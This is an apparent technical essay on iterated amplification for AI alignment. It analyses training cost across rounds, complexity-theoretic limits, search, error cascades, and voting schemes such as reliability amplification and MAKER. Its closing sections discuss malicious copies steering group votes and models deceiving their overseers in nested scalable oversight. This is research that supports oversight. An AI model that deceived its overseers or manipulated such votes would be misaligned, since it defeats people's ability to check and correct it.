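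A single step may be practical for a shallow tree. With ten levels, it takes 2,077 passes per answer, about eleven times as many as two rounds of five levels each. A developer who was very worried about accumulating errors might accept that. With twenty levels, it takes nearly 7,000 times as many passes as the best option in the table. It would use the least compute only if training on one answer took more compute than about two million passes.

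The critics reply that a developer could train a model on groups small enough to run, then have it predict what a large group would conclude without simulating every member. But if the developer uses those predictions to stand in for parts of a larger group and trains on the result, the method is iterated again. Otherwise, the model has to extrapolate from small groups to large ones with nothing to correct it.

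### How the rounds add up

The total training cost of n rounds depends on how much work each round can reuse from the one before. The simplest schedule retrains from scratch every round, which gives a factor of n if each training run costs as much as the baseline. If the overseer makes three calls per answer and each answer is used ten times, those calls raise the factor for twenty rounds from 20 to 22.

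Early rounds have easier questions, so smaller models may be enough for them. If each round's model costs twice as much to train as the one before, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … times the cost of the last one. That sum stays below 2 for any number of rounds, so the training cost would stay within a constant factor even if every model were trained from scratch.

But if the cost doubles each round, the twentieth model costs more than 500,000 times as much as the first, and 200 rounds are infeasible. A longer series needs smaller increases. The table shows the total cost if the first model costs a millionth of the baseline, the last costs as much as the baseline, and the cost grows by the same percentage each round.

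| Rounds | Growth in cost per round | Total, as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 1.03 |
| 20 | 2.1-fold | 1.9 |
| 200 | 7% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 73 |

The factor stays constant only if the number of rounds grows no faster than the logarithm of the baseline's training compute. Halving the task can meet this condition, because doubling the task's size adds only one round, while the baseline's compute at least doubles if ordinary training needs compute at least in proportion to task size. The total is then about twice the baseline, provided that small models can learn the early levels and the overseer's calls per answer stay limited. Peeling off one step at a time fails the condition, because a task twice as large takes twice as many rounds.

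The third schedule keeps training the same model while its target improves, as Christiano and colleagues did. The model doesn't have to relearn what it knows, but useful answers may not be available at first. In the shuffling puzzle, they drew training questions evenly from the five levels. Suppose each level takes M examples to learn, and learning one doesn't help with the others. Supervised learning has correct answers for all levels from the start, so it finishes after 5M examples. Amplification can start on a level only after the model has learned the one below. Since a fifth of the questions come from that level, each level takes 5M examples, and all five take 25M. By the same reasoning, in a tree of depth d, amplification needs d times as many examples as supervised learning.

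The slowdown in the experiments was much smaller than fivefold, so learning one level evidently helped a great deal with the next. Shuffling is a favourable case, though, because the same rule for doubling applies at every level. The questions in a transit plan may have less in common. A developer could also reduce the waiting by choosing most training questions from just above the level the model has mastered.

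The overseer adds a small delay. To keep training stable, Christiano and colleagues gave it a version of the model averaged over about 1,000 recent batches of training examples. They found that this didn't noticeably slow learning. But if the model had to learn 1,000 levels strictly one after another, a delay of 1,000 batches at each level would add up to a million batches.

### Training without separate rounds

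Continuous training has no clear boundary between one round and the next. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that separate rounds aren't essential. He was commenting on a proposal to train the model during amplification, distil it further, and then repeat the process. Shah suggested dropping the last two steps. For each subquestion, the system would choose at random whether to split it further or accept the model's answer, with splitting more likely when a second model predicted that the answer would be wrong. The proposal's author had considered something similar, but kept the separate distillation step because it allowed more training without further calls to the person.

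Under Shah's scheme the number of levels per answer varies. If every question has two subquestions, and each subquestion is split further with probability r, the first split leads on average to 2r more, those lead to 4r², and so on. When r is below one half, the average total is 1/(1 − 2r) splits per answer, however deep the tree. That is 1.25 splits when r is 10%, 2 when it is 25% and 5 when it is 40%. When r is exactly one half, the average number of splits grows in proportion to the depth, and above one half it grows exponentially.

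The compute per answer therefore stays bounded only if the system accepts more than half of the model's answers, or more than nine in ten if each question has ten subquestions. A model that has just started training can't reach that acceptance rate on hard questions, so training still has to start with easy ones and move up the tree.

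## Whether the work in each round stays bounded

The schedules above assume that each new level takes about as much training as the one before. The 2018 experiments fit that assumption, since Christiano and colleagues used a network of one fixed size at every level and it learned all five puzzles. But those puzzles were small and regular. A messier tree might need a bigger network or many more examples at each level. Each round would then take more computation than the last, even though the overseer still went down only one level.

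### The hardest trees

Two players take turns setting the variables in a logical formula to true or false, and the first player wins if the formula comes out true. Can the first player force a win?

The overseer can easily split this question by asking who wins if the next choice is yes and who wins if it is no. The first player needs only one of those choices to lead to a win on their own turn, but needs both to on the opponent's turn. With n variables, the tree has n levels and 2^n endings. The game is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class that amplification reaches with perfect training, because every problem in that class can be translated into such a game in polynomial time.

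Now suppose that distillation worked perfectly at every level with a network of modest size.

1. For every formula length, some network would answer all games of that length correctly in one pass. Its size, counting both the weights and the digits in each weight, would grow no faster than a fixed power of the length.
2. One pass is a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic operations, so an engineer could build each network as a circuit of ordinary logic gates. The size of the circuits would also grow polynomially.
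3. The problems that such circuits can solve make up the class *P/poly*. It allows a different circuit for every input length, with any wiring at all, however long it would take to find. So it makes no difference how long the training ran.
4. Since every problem in PSPACE translates into the game, all of PSPACE would lie in P/poly.

Few complexity theorists believe that conclusion, though nobody has disproved it. If it were true, the weights of a modest network could serve as a short proof about an astronomically long computation, and a sceptic could use random numbers to check the result in polynomial time. Perfect distillation is even less plausible for the larger trees in Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, because it would also put every problem solvable in exponential time into P/poly.

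It follows only that distillation has to be approximate or the trees have to contain structure that a network can exploit. The argument concerns the worst inputs as problems grow indefinitely, whereas a problem like planning a city's transit isn't designed by an adversary to be as confusing as possible. The limit also applies to any other way of training a network of that size, including the baseline.

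Tolerating a few errors does not always let the network stay small. For some problems in PSPACE, one can convert any hard input into a batch of random-looking inputs and recover the true answer from the answers to the batch. A network that was right on nearly all random inputs could then be used to solve every input, which leads back to the same unlikely conclusion. On those problems, a modest network must therefore fail on more than a very small fraction of random inputs. A developer who insisted on exact answers would have to keep enlarging the model. If its size doubled with each level, the compute required would again grow exponentially, this time because of the model's size instead of the number of calls.

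In theory, these methods can solve fewer problems when the models are imperfect. Hubinger notes in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* that debate without optimal play reaches only NP, the problems whose solutions a judge can check in polynomial time. In *prover-estimator debate*, one model splits a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. In the existing proofs, the prover's computation contains an exponential factor. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has posed the open problem of finding natural assumptions that would allow a polynomial-time version.

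### Search inside amplification

In March 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 in *Prize for probable problems* for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In the comments, Wei Dai asked about creative insight. People sometimes think about a problem for months before a solution comes to them. Dai guessed that the brain is running a guided search, using rules of thumb that the person can't report, and asked how anyone could split that search into subquestions.

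Christiano replied that if a reinforcement learner can learn to be creative, so can amplification. He said that, leaving safety aside, the overseer can carry out the exponential search. Dai didn't follow, and asked whether this would make amplification exponentially slow, when reinforcement learning presumably isn't.

Christiano answered with the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. It explores a small part of the game tree and trains a network to imitate the result. The next search uses that network to evaluate the positions where it stops, so in effect it looks further ahead.

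William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, described how this would work for a search with two choices at every step. The overseer first searches only to a small depth d0, which takes 2^d0 units of work. The model trains on the results and learns to get them faster, for example by recognizing branches that never contain a solution. With that model's help, the overseer can skip those branches and search to a greater depth d1 with fewer than 2^d1 units of work. A new model trains on those results, and so on. Saunders argued that if each round is efficient enough, all of the training takes fewer than 2^d1 units of work.

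The size of the reduction depends on the pruning. The table shows the number of branches left at the end of a search and the depth a search could reach while following at most 1,000 branches at once.

| Average branches kept at each step | Branches after 20 steps | Branches after 100 steps | Depth within 1,000 branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no pruning) | 1,048,576 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 3,325 | 4 × 10^17 | 17 |
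| 1.2 | 38 | 83 million | 38 |
| 1.05 | 2.7 | 130 | 142 |

If the model prunes equally well in every round, the work still grows exponentially with depth, only more slowly than without pruning. For the work in each round to stay fixed as depth increases, the model has to prune better every round, and what it learned on short problems has to help with longer ones.

Dai doubted that the work in each round would stay bounded. Suppose the task is to find a string of ones and zeros, s, that passes a fixed test together with a given string t. In training on strings of length d0, the model learns that the first bit of s nearly always depends on whether t has an odd or even number of ones. It now has to find a string one bit longer. The copy at the top asks one helper for a solution that starts with 0 and another for a solution that starts with 1. Both questions already specify the first bit, so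 what the model learned is useless to the helpers, and each of them still needs 2^d0 steps. The copy at the top could have used this knowledge, but it is stored in the model's weights, where the copy can't look it up.

Saunders suggested having the overseer ask the model how likely a branch is to contain a complete solution before searching it. The model can learn to answer this quickly, and the search can then use what it has learned about the first bit. If the rule holds nine times in ten, a search that starts with the likelier half and stops when it succeeds opens 1.1 halves on average, compared with 1.5 if it starts with a random half. With an equally good hint for every bit of a 20-bit string that has only one solution, the first complete guess is right 12% of the time, compared with about once in a million for a blind guess. Saunders acknowledged that this improves the average case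 but not the worst case.

But this works because somebody knew which question to ask. Dai's next example was a model that had learned to run an algorithm on t, produce a list of candidates and test them in order. Asking how promising a branch is would not reveal the list. Saunders gave two answers. The first was that it may be enough for some rules of thumb to carry over, and a few general questions about partial solutions might capture much of their value. He compared this to AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, whose move predictor probably missed a lot of what the experts knew but was still good enough to guide the search. The second was that a model that can run the algorithm on short problems might also be able to run it on longer ones. Simple reinforcement learners were bad at this in 2018, so he thought there might be a range of ability in which an unsafe system could solve a problem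 directly and an aligned one could not. He wasn't sure that these answers removed the difficulty entirely.

Some searches have no pattern for a model to learn. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that a partly correct guess looks no better than a wrong one. It would be hard to use what a model learned on shorter inputs to speed up the search for an input that gives a particular output, and each extra bit of input doubles the work. Saunders considered this case irrelevant because people can't solve it either.

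Christiano didn't mind if amplification failed where reinforcement learning also fails. In *Prize for probable problems* he names the two techniques he has in mind, AlphaZero-style learning with search and *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards without a model of its surroundings. Dai objected that a strong enough reinforcement learner could eventually learn to imitate any other AI system, so matching it would mean matching every other AI system. Christiano replied that he wanted to match the learning algorithm itself, not whatever optimisation the trained system might later carry out.

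The worst case is less of a problem by this standard, because a network that can't hold the answers can't hold them after ordinary training either. The standard leaves open whether amplification can learn everything the reinforcement learner can with similar effort. Saunders's extra question could plausibly fix searches where people know in advance what is worth asking about a partial solution. For other searches, the participants in the exchange expressed only hope that the problem could be solved.

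In the discussion under Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano considered whether people could write down an algorithm that behaves well but is exponentially slow, which amplification could then turn into something competitive. He thought that if amplification works at all, there was about an even chance it would be used this way, with an algorithm in place of the person. Dai asked why one wouldn't use an approximation designed for that algorithm. Christiano answered that the approximation has to use the power of the technique it competes with, and he knew of no other proposal that did.

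### Whether the pieces are harder than the task

Even if the search is manageable, the model might have to learn skills along the way that are harder than the one people want. Dai raised this problem using translation as an example, and Christiano awarded him half the prize money for the post and the discussion around it.

A bilingual person can translate a whole sentence without knowing any linguistics. But in the version of amplification under discussion, each person sees only very short messages, so that no input can manipulate them. Nobody sees the whole sentence, so the system has to work out its meaning piece by piece. In Christiano's sketch, the overseer tries every place to cut the sentence in two, asks for the plausible meanings of both parts, and asks which meanings fit together. The system finds the meanings of each part in the same way.

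Dai's test sentence had 20 words. Cutting it in every possible way leads to 3^19 questions about phrases, more than a billion. But the sentence contains only 210 different phrases, so here too storing answers to small questions saves nearly all the work, and the size of the tree isn't an obstacle. However, a network also has to learn to list the possible meanings of a phrase, say how likely each is, and judge whether two of them combine. Dai pointed out that networks in 2018 could learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but as far as he knew, they couldn't learn to apply linguistics well enough to reproduce that ability.

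Christiano agreed, and called this "a general restriction on iterated amplification". He required that learning the full set of subtasks not be much harder than learning the task itself. Without this restriction, the method would be almost trivial, because the tree could contain an entire research programme for building a safe AI and then give that AI the original question. The restriction doesn't limit the computation that the whole tree would take, which he expected to be enormous.

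Large language models have since made the translation example easier, because they learn grammar and idiom from the same text that teaches them to translate. The condition still matters just as much for tasks that lack a large body of text about the intermediate steps.

Dai offered a task that seemed to violate it, which was to predict a property of a molecule from its description. A network may be able to learn this directly from measured examples. But an overseer who knows quantum mechanics would naturally ask for a simulation of the molecule, and learning to carry that out seems much harder than learning to predict one number. An overseer who doesn't know quantum mechanics would have to ask the model to discover it, which is harder still.

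Christiano answered that amplification should find whatever structure lets a reinforcement learner make the prediction, without the overseer having to simulate anything. The full exponential tree would solve the problem easily, but with distillation after every level, many of its branches would get stuck because the model couldn't learn to handle them. Sometimes the only usable structure would be a pattern that predicts well for reasons nobody understands, and its safety would need a separate argument.

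This is a large concession, because it means that a way of splitting a question can be correct and still be useless for training. Dai suggested letting the overseer train ordinary models directly on the measurements and consult them in the next round. Christiano thought the method might end up looking like that, though he expected more natural ways to combine the two. He also thought the overseer would probably still have to be able to reproduce or check most of such a model's implicit reasoning. If so, checking adds back some of the work that the shortcut saved, and k, the number of calls per answer, goes up.

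Some regularities have no inner structure to find. Christiano's example is a random circuit of 20 logic gates in a sealed box, with only its inputs and outputs visible. At some point the only option left is to guess and check. An ordinary learner has to do this too, so it need not raise the overhead factor as long as the overseer can guess and check about as efficiently.

Learning from mistakes is harder to compare. When a neural network mistranslates a sentence, one backward pass computes how every weight contributed to the error. Dai asked what the equivalent would be in a tree of questions. Saunders proposed starting from the correct answer and working back down the tree, asking at each question how the answers below it should have differed. This visits every question once, so it takes about as long as running the whole tree once, or perhaps several times. But the whole tree is too large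 to run. Christiano preferred to record each failure in a database for the overseer to use in later decisions. Saunders noted that if the overseer consulted all past experience at every question, its work would grow with every failure recorded. Someone would have to find a way to keep a summary of the record short while still including the information needed to answer each question.

Whether the subtask condition holds seems to depend on how closely the subquestions resemble the original question. In the 2018 puzzles, the subquestions were mostly smaller versions of the original question, so a network that could learn to answer the original could almost certainly learn to answer the subquestions too. The resemblance is weaker for molecules, because the natural subquestions are about physics and the answer to the original question is a single number.

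Using smaller pieces for safety tends to weaken the resemblance. Dai concluded that amplification could be safe if it split tasks finely enough, or perform as well as the best systems if it didn't, but not both. A competitor could also use amplification with larger, riskier pieces and perform better. Christiano didn't count this against the method, because he was trying to match particular learning techniques and regarded the danger of learning from people as a separate problem. He did expect that a safer tree would have to be bigger to reach the same performance, but he hoped this would add little to the finished model.

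### Covering every subquestion

The model also has to train on every kind of subquestion that the overseer will ask, which took some care even in the shuffling puzzle. Christiano and colleagues drew questions equally from every level. If they had instead picked a number of shuffles from 2 to 63 at random, more than half the questions would have come from the top level and only 3% from the bottom one, on which all the others depend. With 20 levels, only about one question in a million would come from the bottom level.

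Another of their puzzles asks for sums over a table with 64 cells. Each cell has a six-digit binary label, and a question can replace any of the digits with wildcards to cover several cells at once. The overseer answers a question by replacing its first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and adding the two results. There are 665 possible questions with at least one wildcard, but finding the grand total takes only 63 of them, because filling in the wildcards from the left never produces the rest. So the range of questions depends on how the overseer splits them as well as on the task.

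The overseer's next question sometimes depends on the model's answers. In the shortest-path puzzle, the overseer compares two possible first steps by asking how far each is from a point that the model has proposed, so a bad proposal leads to a question about an odd pair of points. This didn't reduce coverage in the experiments because they drew training questions at random from all the pairs on a map of 64 points, but nobody can sample that way from all the questions that might come up in designing a transit system.

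Christiano and colleagues' transit example already lists 27 subquestions under the main one, from interest rates on public debt to waiting times and effects on the landscape. They don't present the list as complete. A model trained only to predict which design would do better in the long run would not have to answer any of these subquestions separately.

The extra range can increase both the number of examples and the size of the model. Suppose a tree needs S kinds of question that have nothing in common, each as hard to learn as the target task. A single model needs about S times as many examples and, at worst, S times as many weights. Training computation grows with the product of the two, so in the worst case it increases by a factor of S². For five kinds of question, that factor is 25, not counting the overseer's calls. The finished model also takes five times as much computation to run,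 which contradicts the claim that amplification adds no computation when the model is used. Training a separate model for each kind reduces the training factor to S and leaves the computation per use unchanged, but gives up any benefit from what the questions share.

If the model keeps its original size instead, the questions have to share its capacity. Christiano and colleagues warn that the mixture of training questions determines how the model divides that capacity, so adding rare subquestions for coverage may make it worse at the questions people care about. Leaving out the rare subquestions saves capacity, but the model may then answer poorly when a tree depends on one of them.

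The factor is close to 1 when all the questions draw on the same knowledge. The factor also depends on the baseline. A competitor that trains a narrow system for one purpose doesn't need to train for coverage at all. If the competitor starts from a general-purpose language model, that model has already been trained on debt, landscapes and waiting times, so amplification adds only the questions that the model can't yet answer.

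## How errors grow or shrink from round to round

Even a model trained on every kind of subquestion will get some wrong. The overseer relies on those answers in the next round, so a mistake about interest rates can make its verdict on a transit system wrong. The next model then learns that verdict as if it were correct.

### One wrong subanswer spoils the whole

Let e be the share of questions at one level that the current model gets wrong. Suppose the overseer splits each question on the level above into b subquestions and needs every answer to be right. At most a share b × e of its own answers then rest on a mistake. Distillation adds δ, the share of questions that the new model gets wrong although the overseer got them right. So

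new error ≤ b × old error + δ.

After n rounds the error can reach δ × (1 + b + b² + … + b^(n−1)), or δ(b^n − 1)/(b − 1).

With b = 10 and δ = 0.0001, each new model misses one in 10,000 of the questions that its teacher got right, but the error rises from 0.01% in the first round to 0.11%, 1.11% and 11.1% in the next three. If the mistakes were independent, the error would be 10.5% in the fourth round and 67% in the fifth. With two subquestions per question instead of ten, the error takes ten rounds to pass 10%. Mistakes that the person makes in splitting questions or combining answers have the same effect as a larger δ.

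To hold the final error at E after d rounds, a developer needs δ = E(b − 1)/(b^d − 1), which shrinks like b^−d. For b = 2, d = 20 and a final error of 1%, the model can make at most one new mistake in about 105 million questions.

Accuracy of that kind can take an enormous amount of training. In many experiments with neural networks, error falls roughly as C^−α, where C is the training computation and α is below 1. Reaching a given δ then takes computation proportional to δ^(−1/α), which here means b^(d/α). If α is one half and b is 2, every extra level doubles the size of the tree but quadruples the training computation, so twenty levels multiply the training computation by about a trillion. In this case, distillation replaces the exponential computation it was supposed to remove with training computation that grows even faster.

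A developer can do somewhat better by requiring different accuracy at different levels. In the twenty-level tree, one mistake at the bottom can spoil up to 524,288 times as much as one at the top, so the easy levels at the bottom need to be far more accurate. They may also take the least compute to learn. A network that finds an exact rule, as it might for shuffling cards, can become almost perfect without following a power law, but there is no exact rule for estimating how long passengers take to board a tram.

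The recurrence also assumes that a person can never get the right answer from a wrong subanswer. Suppose instead that each wrong subanswer makes the person's answer wrong with probability s. Each round then multiplies the old error by bs instead of b. With ten subquestions and s = 5%, the multiplier is one half, and the error never rises above 2δ. With s = 20%, the multiplier is two, and the error still grows exponentially. In a long calculation, s is close to 1, but it may well be low when a person compares two transit designs, because a modest mistake about noise rarely reverses the choice.

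### Reliability amplification

While working on ALBA, his forerunner of iterated amplification, Christiano warned that repeated amplification could quickly push the chance of failure towards certainty, even if it started out exponentially small. He listed this in the notes to ALBA's code among the problems that would make the system fail.

In October 2016 he proposed a remedy called *reliability amplification*, which aims to combine several copies of an agent into a group that fails less often than one copy does. Ordinary fault-tolerant computing does this by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. If each run fails independently with probability ε, the majority is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, so tripling the computation reduces the failure probability from ε to the order of ε².

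Questions like those about a transit plan have too many possible answers for a simple majority vote to work. In Christiano's scheme, three copies discuss the question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals. Two faulty copies can still win the vote, but the chance of drawing two is on the order of ε². With one faulty copy and two good ones, the result depends on whether the good copies can recognise a good answer better than chance. Any advantage over chance helps, and the group can increase it by repeating the procedure. Christiano added this vote to ALBA just before the step in which an agent consults copies of itself, and moved the problem from his list of fatal flaws to his list of things to improve.

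Taking a vote changes the earlier numbers a lot. Suppose the overseer sends each of its ten subquestions to three copies and takes the majority answer. If the copies' mistakes are independent, the new error is 10 × (3e² − 2e³) + δ.

| Round | No vote, δ = 0.01% | Vote of three, δ = 0.01% | Vote of three, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 0.01% | 1.7% |
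| 10 | 100% | 0.01% | 3.1% |
| 14 | 100% | 0.01% | 26% |

In the middle column, the model inherits almost no error from the previous round, and nearly all of its error comes from the latest distillation. Training can therefore continue for any number of rounds without making the model less accurate. The right-hand column shows that this holds only if each distillation adds an error of less than about 1/(12b), or 0.8% for ten subquestions. Above that threshold, the vote only delays the collapse in accuracy.

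Below the threshold, the extra computation is modest. The overseer makes 31 calls per answer instead of 11, counting the one that combines the results. If the model trains on each answer ten times, the overhead factor per example rises from 1.4 to 2.0, regardless of the tree's depth. The claim about constant cost per round therefore still holds despite the growth of errors, provided that the three copies fail independently.

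### What the vote costs in ability

Christiano also noted that copies that spend part of their time arguing and criticising have less time to think about the question, so the group may be less capable than one copy working alone with the same time limit. The number of calls doesn't measure this loss. A developer who alternates between amplification and voting could in principle make no net gain in capability.

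Suppose that one step of amplification adds u units of capability and multiplies the chance of failure by F, while one vote takes away v units of capability and divides the chance of failure by R. To end a long series with the same reliability as at the start, a developer who takes m amplification steps needs r votes, where F^m = R^r. Taking logarithms gives r = m × log F / log R. The series gains capability only if m × u is greater than r × v, or

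u / log F > v / log R.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, on a logarithmic scale, and the right side is the capability given up to restore one unit of reliability.

With ten subquestions, F is 10. A vote that reduces the failure rate from 0.0001 to 0.00000003 has an R of about 3,300, so one vote offsets three and a half amplification steps, and u may be as small as 0.28v. But if good copies are so poor at recognising each other's good answers that a vote only halves the failure rate, each step needs 3.3 votes, and u must exceed 3.3v. Nesting three or four votes inside each other also takes 27 or 81 times as many calls per subquestion, which raises the overhead factor per example to about 10 or 28. This factor is still constant, but it may be too large for a developer with little time.

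Christiano argued that if votes reduce failures more than proportionally, as with ε², the condition holds for any small enough ε. He thought the condition plausible in general but not certain. He considered a solution to cascading failures essential because they could otherwise be fatal to attempts to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

### When the copies fail together

In Christiano's argument, ε is the probability that an agent drawn at random is malicious on every question, so each of three draws has its own separate chance of being malicious. By contrast, δ is the share of questions that one trained model gets wrong, and three identical copies of it may give the same wrong answer to the same question. If most samples of the model's answer to a question are wrong, a vote makes the failure more certain. Christiano treated inputs of this kind as a separate problem.

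A vote therefore needs some source of variety. The copies might sample at random from a range of likely answers, receive differently worded questions, or split the question in different ways. Another option is to train three separate models on the same answers. In the example with ten subquestions, this raises the overhead factor from 2.0 to 4.0, because training now takes three times as much computation too. Separate models can still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same data.

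Distillation can remove some random errors on its own. If an overseer errs in one run out of ten, differently each time, a model that learns the most common answer to each kind of question will be right more often than the overseer. Christiano made a related argument that in reinforcement learning, an overseer that fails 1% of the time changes the average reward for an action by only about 0.01, so the learner should still avoid very bad actions. However, a model that imitates the overseer's whole range of answers copies the failures too. None of these methods removes a mistake that the overseer makes every time. The same problem arises when language models train on the verdicts of unreliable checkers.

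Voting may also fail to remove errors when a question has many good answers. In Christiano's example, the agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies can't tell which answers are good, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for any number of options. Drawing more samples doesn't let a system identify the bad option without further information, such as the result of a test or a proof check.

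They also prove a more hopeful result, that a weak judge can be enough if the system repeats each comparison. Suppose a judge comparing a good proposal with a bad one chooses the good one with probability 1/2 + σ. If the system repeats the comparison r times with independent mistakes and takes the majority, the chance of error falls at least as fast as e^(−2rσ²). The number of comparisons needed for a given error rate therefore grows as 1/σ² as the judge gets weaker.

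In one experiment, a language model proposed repairs to software, and a judge had to pick one that worked. With more information about the surrounding code, the judge's advantage over chance rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and the system achieved 40% of the possible improvement, up from 24%. By the formula, reducing the error on a single pair to 1% would take about 1,400 comparisons with the smaller advantage and 280 with the larger. These estimates assume that the judge has the same advantage on every pair. An average of 0.09 can include pairs on which the judge usually prefers the bad repair, and repeating the comparison on those pairs makes the wrong choice more likely.

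Selection worked much better with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. With one attempt per program, the model repaired 67% of the programs in a standard test. With eight attempts, it produced at least one correct repair for 79% of them, the most that selection could achieve, and the selection system got 76.4% right. Nothing was distilled from these selections, so the experiment supports the vote within a round but doesn't show what would happen over a series of rounds.

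Christiano's scheme also needs copies of roughly equal ability. With three copies, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 3ε. If the faulty copy is no cleverer than the others, they can usually spot its bad proposals. If it is much cleverer, it can tip the choice between two honest proposals towards one with a flaw the honest copies can't detect, and the group may then fail more often than a single copy.

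Voting on one action at a time can also fail on long tasks if each copy has its own plan. The first vote commits the group to one copy's plan, and if that copy later fails, the others may not know how to continue. Christiano thought the copies would have to agree on a shared plan that any of them could carry on, which takes still more of their time.

### A million steps without a mistake

The most striking demonstration of voting avoids this last problem by making every step tiny. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. The goal of the puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. At the time, language models working alone could reliably manage only five or six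 disks.

In MAKER, each call to a language model makes one move. The prompt contains the positions of the disks, the previous move and the general strategy. The model returns its move and the new positions, which go to the next call. For each move, the system collects answers until one is ahead of every other by k votes. In the worst case analyzed, all the wrong answers agree. If each answer is right with probability p, the right answer then wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

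A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong has effectively no chance of completing the puzzle without voting. Its chance is about 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 with gpt-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive model, and the system made no mistakes.

The k that a task needs grows only with the logarithm of its number of steps, s, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s × log s. The saving depends on keeping the steps small. If one call makes several moves, the vote is between whole sequences, and samples rarely agree on a long one. With one mistake per 1,000 moves and the same k, making 1,000 moves per call multiplies the compute by 2.7, and making 10,000 multiplies it by about 22,000. A developer who plans to cover several levels of a question tree per round would therefore do well to vote within the round as well as on its result.

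The mistakes in MAKER weren't fully independent. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because rambling often reflects confused reasoning. Without these filters, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than expected. One move took 18 votes to settle. Two of the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues printed for it misread the same peg, mistaking the bottom disk for the top one. The right answer won, but if the model had been slightly more prone to this misreading, the vote would have selected the wrong move with great confidence.

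MAKER used no distillation. The model's weights never changed, and the system made more than three million calls to carry out one solution. Iterated amplification would instead try to train a model, over about twenty rounds, to give any one of the million moves in a single pass. MAKER therefore shows that voting can suppress errors over a very long chain of dependent steps, but it still did all the computation that distillation is supposed to save.

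The strategy in the prompt also made the task easier than most, since no call had to decide how to split the problem. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model choose the splits too. The system multiplied numbers by repeatedly splitting the problem in two, voting on each split and each result. With enough votes, it solved all of the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. This experiment is closer to a question tree, although multiplication still has one right answer that samples can agree on.

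*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) interprets MAKER as a recurrence like the one above, in which the error shrinks at each level to a floor near zero. Its model covers agents that either certify a claim soundly or fail to reach a verdict, but not debate between language models, where a message may be persuasive but wrong. Many answers in an amplification tree would be more like the messages in a debate.

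### Why errors fade in policy iteration

*Policy iteration*, an older method from reinforcement learning, also alternates between improving and approximating, and there are proven limits on how far its errors can grow. It starts with a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. It estimates how much reward that policy will earn from each situation, switches to the actions that look best according to the estimates, and repeats. Looking one action ahead corresponds to amplification. In the approximate version, a trained model supplies the estimates, and its errors correspond to δ.

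Rewards in the distant future count for less. A reward t steps away has the weight γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is below 1. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) shows what this does to the errors:

accumulated error = newest error + γ × accumulated error so far.

This is the pessimistic recurrence with γ in place of b. Since γ is less than 1, earlier errors shrink each round, and the sum cannot exceed the largest single error divided by 1 − γ after any number of rounds.

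If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the eventual policy falls short of the best one by at most 2γε/(1 − γ)². *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that the constant is tight, meaning that policy iteration does this badly in some problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) derives a related bound for a single improvement step. With γ = 0.99, acting on imperfect estimates can lose up to 198 times their error, which the survey calls "pessimistic but finite".

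The protection weakens as the future counts for more. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.0001, the bound allows a loss of 0.2% of the highest possible total reward at γ = 0.9, 2% at 0.99, and 20% at 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the bound goes to infinity. *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) gives a finite bound for systems without discounting, if every policy can eventually lead from any situation to any other. In such a system, the effects of past events fade over time, including those of early mistakes.

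A question tree has neither kind of protection by default. A fact at the bottom may matter as much as the last step at the top, and the effect of a wrong answer doesn't fade. Policy iteration also receives real rewards in each round, which can correct a bad estimate, whereas the overseer in iterated amplification often has only the model's answers to go on. The bound is good evidence that repeated improvement and approximation can be stable, but it carries over to amplification only where something makes the multiplier bs smaller than 1, such as a vote, a check against real-world evidence, or a person who isn't misled when one answer in ten is wrong.

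### Oversight in stages

In amplification, models may also deceive their overseers, and the mistakes this causes aren't random. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied *nested scalable oversight*, in which a trusted weak model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. They assumed that every stage must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

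They measure ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Suppose the final model is g points more capable than the first overseer, and n equal stages cover the gap. Let a be the overseer's advantage, in points, when both sides are equally capable. The overseer might have this advantage because, for example, spotting a trick is easier than inventing one. If each point of general ability is worth one point in the oversight game, each stage succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400)).

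More stages make each step easier but add more chances to fail. The table applies the formula to two cases.

| Stages | Success with g = 500, a = 200 | Success with g = 1,000, a = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 18% | 90% |
| 3 | 16% | 94% |
| 6 | 8% | 95% |
| 10 | 3% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 92% |

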